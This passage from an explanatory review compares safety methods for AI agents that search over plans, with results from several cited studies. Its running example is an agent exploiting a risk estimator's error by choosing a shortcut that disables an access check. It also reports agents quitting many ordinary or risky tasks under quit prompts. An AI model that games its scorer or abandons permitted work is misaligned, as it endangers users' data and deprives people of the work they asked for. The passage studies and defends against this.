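Suppose the agent has found 20 versions of the repair, each worth 0.80, and one shortcut worth 0.95 because the estimator wrongly scored it as harmless. Ordinary selection always takes the shortcut, while softer selection with β/σ at 20 takes it 50% of the time. But softer selection does worse when the estimator is right. The shortcut is then worth 0.75 at λ = 2, and softer selection still takes it 1.8% of the time, whereas ordinary selection never does.

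Khattar and colleagues tried four values of β on their simulated robot arm, with 75 candidate movements per decision. The table gives the results they highlight for each kind of verifier error.

| Verifier error | β | Tasks completed safely | Episodes with a violation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Errors in object positions | 2 | 44.5% → 45.8% | 9.8% → 8.2% |
| Arm responds too weakly | 16 | 48.7% → 53.0% | 7.8% → 5.2% |
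| Arm responds too strongly | 8 | 47.8% → 52.2% | 9.5% → 7.2% |

Softer selection undid much of the damage from the verifier's errors, since ordinary selection with a perfect verifier had violations in 4.5% of episodes. But the two largest drops were only about 16 and 14 episodes out of 600, and the team picked each β after seeing results on the same tasks. No single β was best for every error and both measures, and most of the benefit disappeared at β = 0.5.

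#### Refitting the weights

The team also refitted the weights on the safety and task scores. They used saved decisions to choose the weights that gave the selected movements the highest average score in an accurate simulator. In the table, λ is the safety weight divided by the task weight, and it was 1 before refitting. The versions with the original and refitted weights both used softer selection.

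| Verifier error | Fitted λ | Tasks completed safely | Episodes with a violation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Errors in object positions | 0 | 45.5% → 47.7% | 8.5% → 9.2% |
| Arm responds too weakly | 1.27 | 54.2% → 48.8% | 3.2% → 5.1% |
| Arm responds too strongly | 0.48 | 52.3% → 53.9% | 5.4% → 4.4% |

When the arm responded too strongly, refitting reduced violations on the hardest tasks near a person from six episodes in 50 to two. Overall, however, refitting made violations more common for two of the three errors.

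When object positions contained errors, the fitting procedure set the safety weight to zero. It maximised an average of safety and task progress, and the predicted safety scores were apparently too noisy to improve that average. A designer who tunes λ this way could remove the penalty unintentionally. A lower bound on λ, or a fit that minimises violations directly, would prevent this.

The other two results are odd, because violations moved in the same direction as λ, rising in one and falling in the other. Refitting also changed how strongly the search favoured high scores, so λ may not be the cause. The team fitted the weights for these two errors on only 90 decisions from three tasks.

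### Staying close to the agent's ordinary behaviour

Softer selection still picks a plan almost every time if its score is high enough. Another approach limits how much more likely any plan is to be selected than to be proposed by the agent.

A *quantiliser* does this by ranking the plans that the agent would ordinarily propose and choosing at random from the top fraction, q. Jessica Taylor proposed it in *Quantilizers* (2016) as a safer alternative to an agent that always maximises its score. No plan becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before, so for any harm that has a cost of zero or more,

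expected cost with the quantiliser ≤ (1/q) · ordinary expected cost

Suppose one in 1,000 of the agent's ordinary plans is unsafe. The quantiliser with q = 0.05 picks an unsafe plan at most 2% of the time, even if the estimator rates every unsafe plan as zero risk. In the case that Wachi and colleagues constructed, best-of-N with about 3,000 draws picks an unsafe plan 95% of the time at the same rate of unsafe plans.

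The guarantee depends on how safe the agent's ordinary behaviour is. If 5% of its plans switch off the access check, the limit at q = 0.05 is 100%, which is no protection. The limit also weakens if the agent quantilises each step separately, because three steps at q = 0.05 can make a sequence 8,000 times as likely as it ordinarily is. Like the other results for independently drawn plans, the limit does not apply directly to tree search.

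#### Coverage and pessimism

A quantiliser limits the change in probability for every plan separately. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, work with an average instead. Their *coverage coefficient*, C, is

C = Σ π(y)² / p(y)

where p(y) is the ordinary probability of response y and π(y) is its probability after selection. C is 1 if selection changes nothing and 5 for a quantiliser with q = 0.2.

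The coverage coefficient C and the reward model's error provably limit what any selection method can achieve. If a good way of responding has a coverage coefficient of 16 and the reward model has a root-mean-square error of 0.1, then for any selection method there is a problem with these values on which it falls short of that way of responding by at least ¼ · √(16 × 0.1²) = 0.10. Clever selection therefore cannot fully make up for inaccurate scores on responses that the model rarely gives.

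Their method applies *pessimism*, which means distrusting estimates backed by little evidence. It draws candidates and rejects some at random, favouring high scores while limiting C. They prove that this makes the best possible use of the reward model and that performance does not decline as N grows. On GSM8K, accuracy rose and then fell under best-of-N but did not fall under their method.

#### The limit on safety hacking

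Wachi and colleagues apply the same idea after a hard filter. Let κ be the share of unsafe responses among those that pass the filter, and measure C relative to the ordinary responses that pass. The probability of selecting an unsafe response is then at most

κ + √( (C − 1) · κ · (1 − κ) )

With 2% contamination and a coverage coefficient of 5, the limit on the rate of unsafe choices is 0.02 + √(4 × 0.02 × 0.98) = 0.02 + 0.28, or 30%. This limit does not depend on N, but it allows a high rate of unsafe choices for a filter that was 98% clean.

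The worst case is also possible. A method that makes unsafe responses 15 times as likely, bringing them to 30% of selections, has a coverage coefficient of 5. A quantiliser with the same coefficient would select an unsafe response at most 10% of the time, because it cannot make any response more than five times as likely. For best-of-N, the coefficient is about N/2, so the limit on unsafe selections reaches 100% by N = 100.

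The team's method, *constrained pessimistic sampling*, multiplies the ordinary probability of each response that passes by

max( 0, (score − t) / β )

where t is a cut-off that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Responses that score below t have no chance of selection. Clipping very high and very low scores keeps C at or below 1 + (range of scores) / β, so a range of 4 with β = 1 gives the coefficient of 5 used above.

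Suppose the data-job agent is equally likely to propose a misjudged shortcut scored 0.95, a repair scored 0.80 and a report scored 0.10. With β = 0.5, the method takes the shortcut 55% of the time and the repair 45%. With β = 0.05, it always takes the shortcut. The method reduces the search's preference for the shortcut but cannot detect that the shortcut is misjudged.

In Wachi and colleagues' experiment with language models, the method's effect depended on the reward model. Beaver's rankings made unsafe selections more common as N grew, and the method kept the unsafe rate closer to that of a random choice among the responses that passed. With Skywork, the method chose unsafe responses 8.7% of the time at N = 256, compared with 6.8% for plain selection. Skywork's rankings tended to favour safe responses, so the method lost some of that benefit by following them less closely.

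#### Penalising unfamiliar responses

In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) argue that Huang and colleagues' method is too conservative because it holds back all unusual responses, including good ones. Their alternative, *caution*, subtracts a second penalty from the score. A small network learns to predict the reward model's internal representation of ordinary responses. The penalty is the size of the network's prediction error, because a large error probably means the response is unlike those the network learned from.

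The table gives accuracy at the best N, then at N = 512. The team trained the small network only on GSM8K.

| Benchmark | Reward model alone | Reward model with caution | Caution alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K | 79.3%, 71.5% | 82.6%, 81.1% | 81.3%, 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5%, 8.5% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 13.6%, 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3%, 1.7% | 18.5%, 11.0% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

Caution prevented most of the decline on GSM8K. On the two harder benchmarks, choosing the most familiar response without using the reward model worked best. Part of the benefit may come from formatting. In one example from the paper, caution moved a wrong answer from first to 996th out of 1,000, and the team thinks it looked unfamiliar partly because the answer format was missing.

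Yu and colleagues expect the method to carry over to safety tasks, but they did not test this, and unfamiliar actions are not necessarily unsafe. Switching off a check that keeps failing may be a common fix in the model's training data, while a careful repair of a rare fault could look unfamiliar, in which case caution would lower the repair's score. Caution makes more sense as a penalty for when the estimator may be unreliable, used alongside the penalty for estimated risk.

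### Narrowing the available actions

A search cannot choose an action that never enters the tree. *Constraints-of-Thought* (Alrashedy, Srihari and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to turn a user's strategy into pairs of an intention and a rule that a program can check. In the board game Risk, the intention might be to reinforce a border and the rule to place five troops on a particular territory. When MCTS expands a node, the language model proposes actions and the program discards those that break the rule.

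On 100 examples from the board game Risk, applying the rules during the search took 9.8 seconds per example, compared with 13.6 seconds for filtering finished candidates. It also produced troop placements closer to those people had chosen, with a distance of 0.75 instead of 0.86. Filtering afterwards often failed because an early step had already broken a rule, which made the rest of the plan useless.

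In the data job, the rule could be that no edit may change the access settings. Such a rule blocks accepted unsafe choices at any λ. It also blocks missed ones if the program checks the edit itself instead of consulting the risk estimator. A safety rule would need stricter handling than the published algorithm gives, however:

- The algorithm applies one rule to each simulated run, so a safety rule would restrict only one of them. It would have to apply to every run.
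- If no proposed action satisfies the rule, the algorithm admits actions under another test. A safety version should stop.
- A final check deletes forbidden actions from the finished plan without repairing it. If it deleted a forbidden method of making a backup, the agent could go on to overwrite data that it had never backed up.

Rules can also be wrong. Alrashedy and colleagues report that the language model sometimes misread the user's strategy, wrote rules that excluded good actions, or left out rules when the request was vague. As they corrupted more of the rules, up to 30%, the troop placements gradually got worse. That is reassuring for a game, but a single wrong rule about access settings could expose the customer table.

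All the tests measured task performance. Permissions set outside the search are more dependable for safety. If the account running the agent doesn't have permission to change the access check, any attempt to change it as a shortcut will fail, even if the language model proposes it and every rule allows it.

### Searching only after an alarm

An agent can reduce its exposure to misjudged plans by searching only when its first plan looks dangerous. Deng, Lan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Risk-Triggered Search* on simulated robots and mazes controlled from images.

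1. A trained policy proposes a default plan.
2. A world model predicts what would happen at each stage of the plan, and a small network scores the risk of each prediction.
3. If every stage is below the risk threshold, the agent carries out the plan without searching.
4. Otherwise it searches, generating 128 candidates in each of three rounds.
5. Among the candidates that pass the same risk test, it chooses the one closest to the default plan. If none passes, it stands still or takes a low-risk candidate, depending on the configuration.

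The search looks for the smallest safe change rather than the highest task score, so it should be less likely to exploit errors in the task value. It can still choose a plan whose risk the network has underestimated.

If closeness to the default plan is measured by ordinary squared distance, a robot whose plan moves straight at a wall with speed v will always stop rather than turn and slide along the wall. Stopping gives a squared distance of v², while sliding at speed w gives v² + w². Deng and colleagues add a second term for the change in speed, (w − v)². The total is then 2v² for stopping but only 1.5v² for sliding at half speed, so the robot keeps moving.

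| Task | Reached the goal safely | Runs with a violation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Moving between two rooms | 75.5% → 88.2% | 21.5% → 2.3% |
| Jointed arm | 8.5% → 50.2% | 84.5% → 37.8% |
| Maze | 50.0% → 77.3% | 50.0% → 8.6% |
| Moving a cube | 97.5% → 97.9% | 2.3% → 1.1% |
| Pushing an object | 75.6% → 75.7% | 16.5% → 15.4% |

The first figure in each pair is for an agent that always follows the default plan. The benefit was large in navigation and small in tasks that required contact with objects.

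Skipping unnecessary searches reduced computing time by 18% to 70%, compared with searching at every step. In 1,968 paired runs, both versions took the same actions, because the search would have returned any default plan that passed the risk test, since that plan's distance from itself is zero.

The search trigger is no safer than the risk network behind it. The networks detected 79% to 96% of hazardous plans and raised false alarms on 2% to 11% of safe ones. If the default plan is a dangerous shortcut that the network misses, the agent carries it out without comparing it with alternatives. On the maze, letting the agent search on at most half the steps raised safe arrivals from 75.8% to 83.9%, because fewer detours meant fewer timeouts, but it also raised violations from 9.1% to 15.9%.

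The trigger would also help an LLM agent on a live system, because fewer searches mean fewer trial actions. Nobody seems to have tested it in that setting.

### Stopping or asking a person

The simplest way to let an agent stop is to tell it that it may stop. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 12 language models in 144 scenarios, where another model simulated tools such as bank accounts and door locks. The instructions were harmless but left out something important, such as which of two people with the same name should get access to a house.

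A simple prompt gave the agent the option to quit. A stronger one required it to quit if, for example, it could not rule out negative consequences or needed more information to act safely. On a scale from 0 to 3, average safety rose by 0.17 with the simple prompt and 0.40 with the stronger one, while average helpfulness fell by 0.007 and 0.03, respectively. The table gives results for four of the models with the stronger prompt.

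| Model | Safety | Helpfulness | Tasks it quit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.01 → 2.22 | 1.05 → 1.03 | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 0.89 → 1.87 | 1.16 → 0.85 | 58% |
| GPT-5 | 1.78 → 2.11 | 1.96 → 1.91 | 12% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 → 0.41 | 0.78 → 0.81 | 0% |

Helpfulness fell by 0.03 points on average across all the models. It fell by an average of 0.10 among the six proprietary models but rose by 0.04 among the six open ones, most of which rarely quit. Bonagiri and colleagues suggest that helpfulness fell so little because the agents mostly quit tasks they would have handled badly anyway.

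All 144 scenarios were designed to be risky, so the study does not show how often the same prompt would make an agent abandon ordinary work. An agent that followed the stronger prompt literally would abandon much of it, because an agent can rarely rule out every negative consequence. A language model did all the scoring, and the models are from 2025 or earlier.

Quitting can prevent an unsafe action if the acting model detects a danger that the risk estimator missed. It works less well as an ordinary option in the search, because a misjudged shortcut can outrank it. For example, a shortcut wrongly valued at 0.95 would rank above asking a person, valued at 0.70. The agent therefore needs to be able to stop at any point, regardless of the scores.

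### What the additions cost

| Addition | Task success | Computation | Human time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hard filter | falls when it removes safe plans | one check per plan, less work if it prunes early | setting and testing the threshold |
| Softer selection | safe completions up 1 to 4 points on a robot arm | almost none | tuning β |
| Refitted weights | safe completions down 5 to up 2 points | replaying saved decisions | choosing representative tasks |
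| Caution | up 10 points on GSM8K at N = 512 | about as much again as scoring each response | little |
| Narrower actions | falls when rules are too strict | 28% less time than filtering afterwards | writing and checking rules |
| Search after an alarm | arrivals down 5 to up 24 points | 18% to 70% less than searching at every step | labelling violations for training |
| Stopping | helpfulness down 0.03 out of 3 | less, because runs end early | answering every stop |

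These figures come from different tasks and measures, so they can't be used to rank the methods. They suggest that safety need not require much computation, since several additions reduce it.

Human time is harder to limit. Suppose an agent runs 500 jobs a day and each stop takes a person five minutes to resolve. The stops would take about five hours a day to resolve at GPT-5's quit rate of 12%, and 30 hours at Claude 4 Sonnet's rate of 72%. Ordinary jobs should trigger fewer stops than the study's risky scenarios, but a person who answers dozens of questions a day may start approving requests without reading them.

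Combining additions to a penalty can make an agent ask more unnecessary questions. Suppose a penalty for unfamiliarity lowers the value of an unusual but harmless repair from 0.80 to 0.65. If asking a person has a value of 0.70, the agent now asks about a repair it could have made safely on its own.
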